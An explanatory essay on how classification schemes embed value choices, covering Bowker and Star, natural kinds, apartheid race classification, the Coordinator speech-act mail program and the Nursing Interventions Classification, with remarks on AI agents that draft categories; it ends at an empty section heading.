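# Value choices hidden in the categories AI agents propose for organizing work

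## How a category can carry a value judgement

A classification scheme is a set of categories with rules for placing things in them. Libraries use such schemes to shelve books, hospitals use them for billing, and any sizeable organization has dozens, such as job grades, cost codes, ticket types and classes of contract. A taxonomy is a classification scheme in which broad categories divide into narrower ones. Committees and specialists used to write nearly all classification schemes, but AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over several steps, choosing their own actions and using tools) now write them too. Given a pile of messages, tasks or contracts, an agent returns a list of categories with every item sorted into them.

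Drawing up a list of categories means deciding which things count as the same kind of work, which kinds get a name, and which end up under "other". Different choices suit different people, even though the list reads as a description of the work.

Take nine requests that reach an office support desk in one week. The example is invented, but nothing in it is unusual.

| Request | By type of problem | By who is stuck |
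|---|---|---|
| Clerk locked out of email | Login | Accounts |
| Sales rep locked out of the customer database | Login | Sales |
| Lawyer locked out of the document store | Login | Legal |
| Recruiter locked out of the payroll site | Login | Personnel |
| Handheld scanner dead | Equipment | Warehouse |
| Label printer jamming | Equipment | Warehouse |
| Badge reader failing at the loading door | Building | Warehouse |
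| Stock program freezing | Software | Warehouse |
| Receptionist asks who mends chairs | Other | Reception |

Sorting the requests by type of problem puts logins first with four, and no other type has more than two. A manager reading that would probably buy a password-reset tool, which helps four people at desks. Sorting them by who is stuck puts the warehouse first with four requests, and every other team has one. The same manager would then probably send a technician to the warehouse. Every request is in the right category both times, but the count by problem makes the warehouse's troubles look small because they are of several types, and the count by team does the same to the lockouts because each one hit a different team.

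A lens is the stated purpose or angle from which someone groups items, such as "by type of problem". Picking a lens is a value choice here, because several ways of sorting would work and the choice favours some interests or purposes over others. A help desk that wants fewer tickets has good reason to sort by problem, and a company with late shipments has good reason to sort by team. This becomes a problem when the person who controls the budget sees only one of the two groupings.

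### Where the choices enter

The lens is the easiest choice to spot. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of how medical, racial and nursing categories came about, discuss most of the others. Anyone who builds a scheme has to decide at least the following, and usually does so without announcing it:

- What to count. The desk counted requests. Had it counted hours lost, one dead scanner might have outweighed all four lockouts. And if the receptionist walks down to let couriers in whenever the badge reader fails, no request records the walking. That is invisible work: people do it and need it, but records, budgets or categories do not show it. Nurses have tried to remedy a much larger case with a classification of their own.
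- Which similarities matter. A locked account and a locked door both keep someone out, so a broader "access" category could hold five of the nine requests, with office and warehouse mixed together.
- Granularity, or how finely the scheme divides its subject. In a health insurance company that Star studied with a colleague in the 1980s, doctors wanted the finest possible categories, so that each procedure earned its own payment. Data-entry staff and hospital administrators wanted broad ones, because those were quicker to use. Outsiders saw only the finished form and the codebook.
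- What to call things. "Login fault" puts the blame on the system and "forgotten password" puts it on the user. Bowker and Star tell of an academic who worked out with her therapist which diagnosis to enter on her insurance form. It had to be serious enough for the insurer and harmless if it leaked. They settled on obsessive-compulsive, on the theory that no university would hold that against anyone.
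- The order. The desk could use both lenses at once, with teams nested inside problems or problems nested inside teams. The totals on the summary page would still differ, because summaries usually show the top level.
- The residual category, which is the place for whatever fits nowhere else, such as "other", "general" or "none". The receptionist's chair is there in the sort by problem. Bowker and Star (1996), in *How things (actor-net)work*, suggest that a look at a residual category can reveal biases, or what people value in a given setting. (One of the pair found seven residual folders on a single computer, among them "misc." and "misc. correspondence".)
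- How many cases it takes to earn a category. The tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's list of diseases and causes of death, admits only diseases that are statistically significant. That suits a statistician. A public health official wants to hear about even one case of plague.
- Who may change the scheme. In October 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race in its official data. Multiracial people and their families had marched on Washington over the question, and many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups had opposed the change, fearing that distinctions on which policy relied would disappear. People who file help-desk requests usually cannot even edit the menu they pick from.

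Bowker and Star conclude from cases like these that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another." They think this is inescapable and not bad in itself, but they call it "dangerous" because choosing a category is an ethical choice, even when it looks clerical. A school system that sorts pupils by standardized tests makes some skills visible and hides others. American immigration quotas treated affluent people from Northern and Western Europe as more desirable than poor people from Africa or South America. Their examples even include the victory of VHS over Betamax, which they admit may look ethically neutral.

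"Each" seems too strong for the videotape case, where some people lost money on Betamax but it is hard to say whose point of view was silenced. A weaker claim seems enough for most of the argument. If there is a second workable way to sort the same things, and somebody would have done better under it, the choice between the two favours someone. A reader can check this claim case by case by naming the alternative and who would gain from it.

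Bowker and Star also explain why people who build schemes cannot avoid value judgements by being more careful. An ideal scheme would apply consistent principles, give every item exactly one place and leave nothing out. They found no working scheme that does all this and doubt that one could exist. People disagree about the principles, some items belong in two places, and recording full detail takes too much work, so whoever builds the scheme has to compromise. Coverage, the share of items that fit a named category, is a poor measure of how good the compromise is. The sort by problem covers eight of the nine requests, and renaming "Other" as "General workplace matters" would appear to raise that to nine without helping with the chair request.

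### Do some categories just follow the facts?

Classifying a metal as gold does not seem to favour anyone. Philosophers use the term natural kind for a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests of the people doing the grouping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) offers the chemical elements as the model case. A chlorine atom has seventeen protons, an argon atom has eighteen, and no atom falls between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold with "footwear under $100". Any lump of gold will dissolve in mercury and resist most acids, whereas the $100 limit mostly reflects a shopper's budget. A scheme made of categories like gold would record what is there, and it would be an exaggeration to say that it silenced anyone.

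The usual reply is that such divisions are real, but there are many of them. The philosopher John Dupré calls his version of this view promiscuous realism. He holds that there are countless overlapping ways to classify things, all grounded in fact, and that a person's interests determine which one they use. Gardeners count calla lilies as lilies, while botanists exclude them from the genus *Lilium*. Biologists tracing descent group organisms by ancestry, while those studying decay group fungi, worms and some bacteria together because they all consume dead matter. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, goes further and argues that human aims, including ethical and political ones, determine both which kinds are relevant and where their boundaries best fall. Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, adds that statements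 about things such as depression or obesity are true or false only relative to a choice of categories, and that this choice often rests on values other than the pursuit of knowledge. In the help desk example, "logins are our biggest problem" and "the warehouse is our biggest problem" are both true, each relative to a different choice of categories.

The reply is more convincing for lilies than for chlorine. Laura Franklin-Hall, whose account Brigandt discusses and rejects, would call a kind "natural" only if it serves a wide array of inquirers with different aims and abilities. This is a useful test here, whether or not it is right as metaphysics. Jewellers, chemists and toxicologists all need to tell gold from lead, whereas the help desk and the warehouse manager cannot agree on how to group nine requests. Categories of work may also change the behaviour they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia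 of Philosophy notes that kinds in the social sciences depend partly on people's habits and norms, which may shift in response to the classification. If a form has a button marked "login", for example, some staff will start describing their troubles as login troubles. The objection still has some force, because the scanner is broken however the requests are grouped, and a scheme that hid this would be bad for anybody.

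### A wrong label and a wrong scheme

Filing the jammed printer under "Software" is an assignment error: the item is in the wrong category of a given scheme, and anyone who knows the rules can correct it. The warehouse supervisor who says the scheme should have a category for warehouse trouble is objecting to the categories themselves, so filing every item correctly would not resolve her complaint. The usual measure of quality is the share of items that land in the expected category. It detects only assignment errors, so a scheme can score 100% and still be wrong for the people in it.

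Under apartheid, South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required an official to classify everyone on the register as white, coloured or native, according to the clause quoted in Polity's *Who is entitled to determine the race of a person* (2015). The label governed where a person could live, work and go to school. The Act defined "coloured" as anyone who was neither white nor native. Its designers were open about the judgement involved. Posel's *What's in a name?* quotes the Minister of the Interior saying that the test of race was "the judgement of society". Officials went by hair, speech, friends and jobs, and according to one newspaper they also went by sport, classifying soccer players as native and rugby players as coloured.

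People could object to their own label. According to Bowker and Star, they had thirty days to do so and waited an average of fourteen months for an appeal. Some families who sought to be classified as white kept their children out of coloured schools while they waited, because attendance could later count as evidence against them. Appeals could go as far as the Supreme Court, and some succeeded there. In a December 1961 newspaper report, *Appeal Ruling Holds S.A Family Is White*, the judge asks "What is a white person?", inspects a family's six children, and rules in the family's favour.

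Erasmus, in *Negotiating racial boundaries*, examined 38 reported judgments from 1956 to 1974 about which group a person belonged to. Individuals brought 33 of these appeals and won 24. That success rate is probably not typical, because law reports select cases that set precedents. Bowker and Star put applications for reclassification at about 100,000, few of them successful, whereas Posel calls appeals to the official boards remarkably rare. They may be counting different things.

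The courts could not question the Act itself. They came closest in 1967, when a Dr Arnold, whom officials had classified as Indian, claimed to be Cape Malay. The judge struck down the official definitions of the seven coloured subgroups as "void for vagueness", because one person could fit several of them. He could do so only because the definitions were in a government proclamation rather than an Act of Parliament. In 1968 Parliament put an amended version into a statute, which judges could not strike down. Successful appeals reclassified a person or a family without changing the boundaries between groups. Erasmus observes that judges also helped make the groups concrete by deciding where one ended and another began.

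### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent that drafts a scheme still has to make every choice on the list above. The most obvious differences from human drafting are speed and scale. An agent can read fifty thousand requests and propose categories for them before a committee could meet, so an organization may end up with many more schemes and fewer people who have examined any of them closely. Fluent names make this worse, because a label like "Access and Credentials" looks as though people have already debated it, so readers are less likely to question it than a clumsy one.

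An agent also has no stake in the work. A warehouse supervisor on a committee would have noticed her four requests scattered under three headings and said so. (She might also have pushed for categories that flattered the warehouse, so the lack of a stake is not purely a loss.)

An agent can sort the same requests in ten different ways with little more effort than sorting them once, which no committee would have the patience to do. The best time to do this is early, because schemes become harder to change as records, software, budgets and habits come to depend on them, as has happened with the International Classification of Diseases over more than a century. Changing an established scheme requires a crosswalk, a table that translates the categories of one scheme or version into those of another, and a crosswalk cannot supply information that nobody recorded. If the desk has spent a year recording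 only the type of problem, a crosswalk cannot turn those records into a count by team.

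## The Coordinator: office messages sorted into requests and promises

The Coordinator was an office mail program that Action Technologies sold for IBM personal computers in the 1980s. Before writing a message, the user picked a label from a short menu, such as "Request" or "Offer", and the program used these labels to keep track of who owed what to whom. Fernando Flores and the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd set out the ideas behind it in their 1986 book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. Although the scheme had only a handful of categories and users labeled their own messages, it set off a dispute in print, from 1993 to 1995, over whether such labels serve managers better than the people they manage.

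The labels come from speech act theory, the idea that people use speech to do things as well as to describe them. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that someone who says "I pronounce you husband and wife" is performing a marriage, so it makes little sense to ask whether the sentence is true. In *Computer-Supported Cooperative Work*, Dix, Finlay and colleagues (1993) give the everyday example of someone who says "I'm hungry", which describes hunger but may also be a way to get someone to fetch food.

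John Searle, another philosopher, later sorted speech acts into five kinds, which Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, lists:

- Assertives commit the speaker to something's being true.
- Directives try to get the hearer to do something.
- Commissives commit the speaker to doing something.
- Declarations make something so by announcing it, as at a wedding.
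- Expressives convey a state of mind, as an apology does.

In The Coordinator, directives became "requests" and commissives became "promises". The same words can be different kinds of utterance. Winograd notes that "It's time for lunch" can be an observation or an instruction, depending on who says it to whom.

In *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988) call requests and promises universal across times and cultures. They also report that the programmers who adapted the system to Italian were advised to avoid the usual word for "request", because "Only the government requests. Other people 'invite.'" The designers treated this as a matter of wording, but an Italian office worker might have thought that an invitation differs from a request because one can turn it down gracefully.

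### One request, step by step

Suppose a manager needs a financial report for a meeting on Thursday. She picks "Request" from the menu, which also lists "Offer" and a "conversation for possibilities", meant for ideas that may lead to requests later. She fills in a recipient, anyone who should get a copy, a keyword that groups related conversations and a short heading. Under the prompt "What is your request?" she types whatever she likes. The program then prompts her for three dates: when she wants an answer, when she wants the report and when an alert should appear. She asks for an answer by Tuesday so she has time to get the figures elsewhere if the analyst refuses.

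The exchange now follows a pattern the designers called the "conversation for action". The table leaves out haggling over terms, which either side can start during the exchange.

| Move | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| The manager requests the report | The analyst can promise it, make a counter-offer, decline, or say that he has already done it. The manager can cancel. |
| The analyst promises it | He can report completion or cancel, with or without a new promise. "Decline" is no longer on his menu. |
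| The analyst reports completion | The manager can declare herself satisfied, or reject the report, which puts the promise back in force. |
| The manager declares herself satisfied | Neither side owes anything, and the conversation closes. |

If the analyst picks "Promise", the program drafts the sentence "I promise to do as you request", which he can send unedited. His menu also has labels that leave the state of the request unchanged. "Commit-to-commit" means that he will say by a certain date whether he can promise. "Free-form" covers everything else, and people used it mostly for notes, comments and questions.

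Both people can find the conversation in lists such as "Missing my response", "My promises/offers" and "Commitments due" until it closes. A conversation can close without ending well. For example, if the manager withdraws her request, the conversation drops out of the lists because nothing more is due, even though she never got her report.

The program did not try to understand the text of a message. Its designers left that to people, because the single word "Noon?" is enough to make a request between two colleagues who often have lunch together. An AI agent that sorts office messages reads the text and picks the label itself. If it labels an analyst's "should be fine" as a promise, he might never learn that the promise is on record.

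### Suchman's objections

Lucy Suchman worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and described herself as an anthropologist. In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), she argued that anyone who builds an office system on speech act theory also brings in "an agenda of discipline and control".

Suchman began with speech act theory, which she read as assuming that a speaker has an intention and uses words to convey it. Researchers who study recorded conversations have found that speakers adjust what they mean as their hearers respond, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. "Do we have the March figures anywhere?" may turn out to be a request or an idle question, depending on the reply. A user of The Coordinator has to choose a category for the message before anyone has responded. Suchman thought the designers assumed that an explicit intention is always better than a vague one, and that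 people who leave things vague need correcting.

The designers had already conceded much of this in 1988, when Flores and colleagues wrote that a sender cannot be ambiguous about whether a message is a request, and finds it hard to "suggest" something just to see how the recipient reacts. They compared a person who glances at his watch and stacks the papers on his desk with one who says "I request that you leave." Even a residual category takes on meaning from the named categories next to it. The designers pointed out that choosing "Free-form" does not quite avoid the problem, because "Request" is also on the menu and the recipient can take "Free-form" as a sign that the sender is not asking for anything.

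The record was her next target. Suchman compared it to a bookkeeper's ledger of accounts paid and accounts outstanding, and noted that colleagues could later use it to call one another to account. They would do so in the scheme's terms. If the analyst spends Wednesday rescuing a colleague's budget and delivers his own report on Friday, the record has one late promise and nothing about the rescue, unless somebody opened a conversation for that too. There is some evidence that people adapt to records of this kind in a study of a Norwegian hospital ward that Winograd himself had discussed in 1987. The researcher, Kaasbøll, observed that nurses had a reason to leave mistakes out of the patient file, because patients could sue them and administrators could punish them. (He described the incentive, and did not count how often anyone gave in to it.)

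Suchman's remaining objection was that the designer's vocabulary displaces the one workers already have. She drew on a 1966 lecture in which the sociologist Harvey Sacks discussed a transcript of young people talking about which cars and clothes were likely to get a driver picked up by the police. "Teenager" was a category adults had put them in, while "hotrodder" was their own. Hotrodders decided who counted as one, what the car should look like and how its driver should behave, and they enforced these standards on each other. Sacks called this a revolutionary category. Suchman applied Sacks's question to offices, asking whether the terms people used before the computer scientists arrived were inadequate and, if so, what was wrong with them. She regarded ignoring an imposed scheme, or using one's own instead, as an act of resistance.

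This comparison seems strained. "Teenager" applies to a whole person for years, as South Africa's racial categories did for life, while "Request" applies to one message. The comparison fits schemes that sort people or their jobs much better than it fits The Coordinator. Suchman also wrote that once a conversation is in the diagram, nobody can describe it in any other terms. That is hard to reconcile with the field reports she cites, in which users picked the parts of the system they liked and ignored the rest.

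Suchman's argument was stronger on who could use the labels comfortably. The designers had promised relief from a "panicked, confused atmosphere", but they also said that the system worked best where lines of authority were stable and people felt sure of their own position. Suchman concluded that it reproduced an existing order. The designers' two claims may be consistent, since an office can have a clear hierarchy and still lose track of its promises. But their remark about authority matters for the "Decline" option, which is on everybody's menu but which a junior analyst may not dare to choose. Flores and colleagues recognized that people need to know which requests they can safely turn down. Where they do not know, the record shows a promise as freely given and omits the pressure behind it.

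### Winograd's ledger

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied that Suchman had mistaken a tool for a complete theory of conversation. He agreed that no set of categories could capture everything that goes on between people. But he argued that a choreographer who writes down a dance in notation can still discuss it in other ways, and he saw no reason why a manager with a list of promises should be more limited. Computers cannot work without explicit categories, so he thought the practical question was which purposes such categories suit.

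The notation argument counts against Suchman's claim that no other description remains possible. It applies less to the ledger, since dance notation is not usually used to track what dancers have failed to do on time.

Winograd accepted the ledger comparison, though. His grandfather had started a small business early in the twentieth century and kept its money in his pocket, adding to it when he sold something and taking from it when he bought something. That was fine with an employee or two. As the business grew, he had to know what each sum was for, and the tax authorities wanted written records. A firm with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers could not function if everyone kept accounts in their own way. Bookkeeping is a discipline in Suchman's sense, but it also lets people who have never met make a deal and carry it out. Winograd thought the same was true of requests and promises.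 In his view, large organizations have to standardize, and the open question is how to do it appropriately.

This is the best general defence of standard categories, but it establishes only that distant people need some shared scheme, not that they need this one. Bookkeeping also involves value choices. Accounts usually treat a new machine as an asset and staff training as an expense, so in the year of spending, a firm that trains people looks poorer than one that buys machines. Promises are also harder to record than payments. Two firms can normally establish whether $500 arrived, but whether a report is "complete" depends on what each side took the request to mean. Winograd had written in 1987 that such conditions are not objective and that people can always differ over them.

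Winograd offered some experience of where such systems are appropriate. They had done much better with engineering change orders (formal instructions to alter a product's design) in a large manufacturing division than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. His rule of thumb was that people welcome explicit structure where they already work with forms, and resent it where they used to write to each other freely. The systems also succeeded with hiring paperwork, because law and company policy already required a record. These are one designer's impressions, without figures, and the two workplaces differed in many ways besides how structured their messages were. Still, the pattern is plausible and gives some support to Suchman. The researchers' work probably involved more half-formed ideas, which are hard for a sender to label. With a change order, vagueness about whether somebody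 has agreed to alter a part can be expensive or dangerous.

An appropriate scheme must also leave room for new distinctions. Winograd had given the example of a hospital computer that records each patient's diet as one choice from a fixed list, such as "no salt" or "diabetic". When doctors start to limit cholesterol, the new restriction can apply to any of the existing diets, so someone adds "no-salt low cholesterol" and "diabetic low cholesterol". A further restriction, such as high potassium, multiplies the list again. Recording each feature of a diet separately would have avoided this, but the designer could not have known that in advance. A field for ordinary notes at least lets staff write down what the list leaves out.

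Winograd also conceded that a description of people's work succeeds only if those people help make it. This is close to Suchman's complaint about outside experts, although he thought she undervalued what such experts know.

### Effective for whom?

The field's journal, *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* (1995), printed twelve commentaries on the dispute, including one titled "Do Winograd and Flores have politics?" In *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995), Suchman replied to Winograd and the commentators, taking a narrower and better position than before. She accepted that categories can enable people as well as constrain them, and that only a study of the particular scheme, its setting and its users can show which is happening. She acknowledged that she had worked from what the designers wrote and had not studied the system in use. She now objected to some people deciding which categories are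 good for others. As she read its designers, The Coordinator was built around managers' concerns. She did not consider that oppressive in itself, but she objected that the designers had presented those concerns as everyone's, which hid the concerns of other people.

The commentator Bill Curtis proposed judging these systems mainly on performance and leaving the politics aside. Suchman answered that someone first has to decide what counts as good performance, and that people in the same organization want different things. In the financial report example, the manager might count late reports, while the analyst might count the promises he made because he could not refuse. The Coordinator could reduce the number of late reports while increasing the number of those promises.

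Winograd's argument about scale does not answer this objection, because two companies could coordinate just as well with a menu that included "Suggestion", or one that let people mark a promise as doubtful. His case for shared categories still holds, and so does her question about who picks them. Her original charge of control has much less support. She had no observations of managers using the record against anyone. Some users reportedly ignored parts of the system, but Winograd and Flores had passed on other reports, in which people on large software projects credited it with big gains in productivity. A sympathetic retrospective, *Two Decades Of The Language-action Perspective* (2013), concedes only that the approach had a "slightly rationalistic bias".

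## The Nursing Interventions Classification: making unseen work visible, and the price

The Nursing Interventions Classification lists the treatments nurses carry out, from clearing an airway to calming an anxious patient. A group at the University of Iowa began work on it in 1987, and hospitals now use it to plan and document care. In Iowa, nurses drew up the categories for nursing, whereas the office workers who used The Coordinator had to pick from labels written by outsiders. The Iowa approach comes close to what Winograd thought a successful description of work requires. The nurses still had to decide how much of their work to record, and a fuller record carried risks for them.

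### How nursing dropped out of hospital records

Nurses' notes were the first records that hospital staff destroyed after a patient left. *Classifying Nursing Work* (Bowker, Star and Spasser, 2001) quotes a 1990 textbook on medical records, which says that these notes mainly serve to pass information between nurses and physicians during a stay. Some hospitals therefore removed them from adult patients' files after discharge, stored them somewhere less accessible until the deadline for lawsuits had passed, and then destroyed them.

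Nursing was just as hard to find in the accounts. Hospitals often included its cost in the price of the room, so two patients in identical rooms might pay the same for nursing even if one needed a nurse all night and the other slept. "I am not a bed!" one nurse objected. Bowker and Star add in their 1999 book that nurses filled in for physical therapists at weekends, and that the money for this sometimes went to the physical therapy department.

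Nurses were partly responsible for this too. According to a remark dating back to 1917, no convention ever discussed record-keeping without some agitated nurse asking whether she should neglect her patients in order to write about them. In 1981 Joanne McCloskey, who later became one of the scheme's two main designers, observed that nurses wrote few care plans, even though hospital accreditation and the Medicare insurance programme required them. The nurse's objection in the 1917 remark was reasonable, since writing takes time away from patients. But by one rough estimate nurses already spent about 30% of their time handling information, much of it for doctors and administrators, while having little record of their own work.

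Star and the sociologist Anselm Strauss argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People judge work by indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators count depends on the setting. The podcast Talking About Organizations summarizes three cases from the paper. Sometimes people see the result and overlook the worker, as when a family comes home to a clean house and gives no thought to the cleaner. Sometimes they see the worker and overlook the work, and sometimes they see neither. Nurses fit the second case, because everybody on a ward can see them but few people could say what they did all day. An accountant in another building relies mainly on codes and totals, so work that is obvious at the bedside may be invisible to the person who sets the budget.

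### How the Iowa team built the scheme

In *Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC)*, McCloskey and Bulechek (1995) set out to cover every treatment nurses perform, whether a nurse or a physician initiated it. They hoped the classification would answer basic questions such as what nurses do, whether their work makes a difference, and whether some of their treatments work as well as those of other professions and cost less.

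The team started with a preliminary list that separated interventions, meaning whole treatments, from the activities within them. A large network of nursing researchers then narrowed the list and checked it through expert surveys and focus groups. Nurses at field sites tried out the categories on wards and proposed new ones at regional and specialist meetings. The first book, published in 1992, listed 336 interventions alphabetically.

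The team arranged the nursing interventions using hierarchical cluster analysis, a statistical method that puts the most similar items into small groups and then joins those into larger ones. This produced the scheme's early structure of six domains and 26 classes. By the time McCloskey and Bulechek reported this structure in *The NIC taxonomy structure*, the list had grown to 357 interventions. But Bowker and Star report that the team could set aside a reliable result, or send it to a residual category, if it did not match nursing as the members knew it.

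The team made at least two early choices with its audience in mind. It began with direct care, the work nurses do at the bedside, and left coordination and administration for later. A team member explained that nurses think of nursing as laying hands on patients and would otherwise have ignored the project. The team also left out leech therapy, even though research literature supported it as a normal part of nursing in many parts of the world. Earlier nursing classifications had failed to impress anyone, and the team feared that critics would single out leech therapy. The team added it in the second edition, once it felt that people took the scheme seriously.

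The eighth edition, from 2024, has 614 interventions in 30 classes and seven domains. The University of Iowa College of Nursing's *NIC Overview* lists the domains as basic physiological, complex physiological, behavioral, safety, family, health system and community. The scheme now covers more than direct care, with entries for managing supplies and research protocols.

### Coughing and humor

Every entry in the classification has a label, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. "Cough Enhancement" groups activities that help a patient breathe. A nurse might sit the patient up and have him take several deep breaths, then cough at the end of the last one. The work starts and stops at definite times, and an observer could count how often it happens. A hospital could also check whether patients who received it had fewer chest infections.

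"Humor" has the same four parts. Its definition covers helping a patient to appreciate and express "what is funny, amusing, or ludicrous" for purposes such as relieving tension, releasing anger or coping with painful feelings. The fifteen activities include finding out what kind of humor the patient likes and at what time of day he is most receptive. Others include choosing material that causes "moderate arousal", avoiding sensitive subjects, encouraging the patient to picture a forbidding authority figure in underwear, and stopping if the humor does not work.

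Leaving humor out would also have been a value choice. Cheering people up is part of caring for them, and without an entry it would have remained a matter of the nurse's personality, which hospitals don't pay for. But humor has no clear beginning or end, and Bowker and Star ask whether sarcasm counts. When a nurse jokes while changing a dressing, it is hard to say whether she has performed one intervention or two.

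Members of the Nursing Interventions Classification team noticed that the scheme was strong, perhaps too strong, in complex physiological care, where its developers had specialized, and weaker in community health and social-psychological nursing. They also found clinical interventions easier to define. A count of entries by domain would therefore reflect the developers' backgrounds as well as what nurses do.

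### Comparability, visibility and control

Bowker and Star describe three aims that a classification of work cannot fully achieve together. Comparability means that a category refers to the same thing everywhere. If "injection" meant a needle in one country and a suppository in another, a worldwide count of injections would be useless. Visibility means that the classification includes work that records used to miss. Control, as the nurses wanted it, means that the people doing the work keep enough freedom to use their own judgement.

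Suppose that nurses on two surgical wards help patients to cough. On one ward, they first spend ten minutes talking with each patient who is afraid that coughing will burst his stitches. On the other, they go straight to the breathing exercises. If both wards record "Cough Enhancement", a researcher can compare their totals, but the records won't show the ten minutes. The first ward could add a local category for the conversation, which would show the time but make its totals harder to compare with other wards'. Or the Iowa team could add the conversation to the standard entry for all hospitals. That would make the work both visible and comparable, but a supervisor could then ask nurses on the second ward why they had skipped a required step, even with patients who were not afraid.

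The team met each problem in practice. Studies with different specialties suggested that a specialty would routinely use between 20% and 80% of the terms, and a geriatric hospital has no need for "Newborn Care". The team decided that a hospital should adopt all the labels and definitions unchanged but could make modest changes to the activities. Visibility was a problem for work such as checking the resuscitation cart, which nurses do on every shift. Under a scheme limited to direct care, nobody would be able to bill for that time. "Emergency Cart Checking" later became an entry. The level of detail also annoyed experienced nurses, who disliked being told to shake down a thermometer after taking a temperature and had a rude acronym for such obvious entries.

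The designers responded with deliberate vagueness. They standardized each intervention and gave it a single code, but left its sub-activities open. An entry suggests activities without prescribing which ones a given patient needs or how long each should take. A nurse can record "Cough Enhancement" after a ten-minute conversation or without any conversation. Bowker and colleagues admire this "judicious level of ambiguity", and it does protect nurses from supervisors who would check their work against a list.

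Leaving part of an intervention open also weakens the scheme as a research tool. If two hospitals record the same intervention and one gets better results, researchers cannot tell why from the codes, because the difference may lie in the part the designers left open. The designers wanted the scheme to serve both for charts that nurses fill in during a shift and for studies of which treatments work. This limitation seems acceptable for the charts, but it is serious for the studies.

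### Who does the work once it is on a list

A nurse who does a bit of everything is hard to replace. Once her work is on a list, a manager can ask which items require a nurse. Bowker and colleagues warned that hospitals might use the Nursing Interventions Classification to reassign the "unskilled" parts of nursing.

The scheme's researchers supplied much of what such a manager would need. In *Estimated Time and Educational Requirements to Perform NIC Interventions*, expert raters estimated the time and minimum education needed for each of 486 interventions. They judged that more than 70% needed a registered nurse with basic training and 16% needed a nurse with further education. They considered the remaining 14%, or about 68 interventions, suitable for nursing assistants or licensed practical nurses, who have less training. A hospital can combine these estimates with wages to put a price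 on each intervention. If a registered nurse earns $40 an hour and an assistant earns $20, a half-hour task that either could do costs $20 or $10. The eighth edition of *Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC)*, the book that contains the scheme, still has a part on time and education levels.

The ratings can also help nurses, because a hospital that wants assistants to do more has to argue against a published judgement that most interventions require a registered nurse. But 14% of the entries may take up much more than 14% of the hours, since a short procedure and an everyday chore each count as one entry. An entry also covers only the task it names. A registered nurse who bathes a patient may notice a pressure sore or a change in breathing. If an assistant gives the bath, the record shows the same entry, and these observations may stop without the hospital learning that nurses had been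 making them.

*Nurses' use and delegation of indirect care interventions* (1996) surveyed 171 nurses about 26 tasks done away from the bedside to support patient care, and the nurses would not delegate most of them. The tasks may need more skill than an outsider would suppose. The nurses may also have disliked handing over parts of their jobs, and a survey of nurses cannot distinguish between these explanations.

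Vagueness about activities offers nurses little protection here, because a manager can reassign an intervention without knowing its steps. It also doesn't protect nurses from having their work timed. Bowker and Star cite Ina Wagner, who studied computerized nursing records in French and Austrian hospitals. Wagner found that where a system attached a time to each care activity, nurses learned to assess patients' needs in terms of working time. Those were different systems, but the Iowa scheme now includes times too.

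### Cody's objection

In 1995 William Cody published an open letter to the team in the journal *Nursing Outlook*. He wrote that the theorists who had given nursing "its first academic leg to stand on" appeared to be "deliberately being frozen out". Cody asked why the team's article barely discussed nursing's several rival conceptual models of what nurses are for. He also asked how anyone could standardize the language of nursing by adopting the language of a single paradigm.

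McCloskey, Bulechek and their colleague Toni Tripp-Reimer did not deny this. They replied that a taxonomy radically changed how to construct theory, and that in this new approach the grand models "are not debated, but transcended". They believed nursing had reached the point of abandoning those models as the basis of its science.

Bowker and colleagues call this move clearance, wiping the slate so that a new science can begin. They point out that it put the team in an awkward position, because the team had to defend the profession by saying that nursing was already a science, and justify the new scheme by saying that nobody had yet worked that science out. Tripp-Reimer faced a practical version of this problem when she wanted an entry for "culture brokerage", which means mediating between a patient's culture and the hospital's. Nurses already did it, but she first had to get it into the research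 literature as something they did.

Cody seems right that the scheme favours one view of nursing. Care understood as a continuous relationship does not divide easily into 336 treatments, so a nurse who sees it that way will find her work harder to record than a colleague who thinks in procedures. Saying that the debate has been "transcended" does not answer this objection, because a scheme can favour one side of a debate even if its makers no longer take part in it. The team had a better argument, which was that hospital databases need discrete items and that nursing would stay in the room charge until somebody supplied them. This would justify having a list, though it would not show that the list was neutral.

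Some nurses on the wards also felt this loss. At one test site, they said that learning the scheme and its computer system was like having to go to a new foreign country every day and speak the language. They felt they were going from experts to novices.

### Proving that something is missing

The designers wanted future records to omit nothing vital. Bowker and colleagues think it is largely impossible to verify that nothing vital is missing. Showing that the scheme overlooks some kind of work requires evidence of that work, but once the scheme produces the only records, they contain only what it already names.

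Suppose nurses prevent a few falls a month by moving patients' hands closer to the call button, but the classification has no entry for this. A year of records would show no hand-moving on any ward, and the ward that does it most would look slightly slow because its nurses spend time on something with no code. If a nurse asked for a new entry, a manager could fairly reply that nothing in the data indicates a need for one, so the omission could persist without anyone hiding anything. Claims of completeness make this worse, because people who believe a list covers everything have no reason to look for what it leaves out.

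An AI agent that derives categories from past records has the same problem, because it cannot create a category for work that nobody recorded. Official lists of occupations, such as the US government's O*NET, can also miss tasks that workers do every day.

Nurses can still notice what the classification omits, because they remember what they did even when the computer has no place for it. Users can propose new or revised entries, and the classification has grown with every edition. The counts in University of Iowa College of Nursing's *NIC Books* show a net gain of 97 interventions between 1992 and 1996, but only 11 between 2013 and 2018. The next edition added 49. Some of these may reflect new kinds of care rather than old omissions, but the earlier slowdown was poor evidence that the list was nearly complete.

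Observing nurses and recording what they do can also reveal work the Iowa scheme misses, but only if the observer uses different categories. The instrument in *Assessing time use in long-term institutional care* measures how care staff spend their time, using the Iowa scheme's codes for tasks such as bathing and feeding. This makes its results easy to compare with other records, but an observer using those codes is likely to overlook much of the work they leave out.

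### Three decades of use

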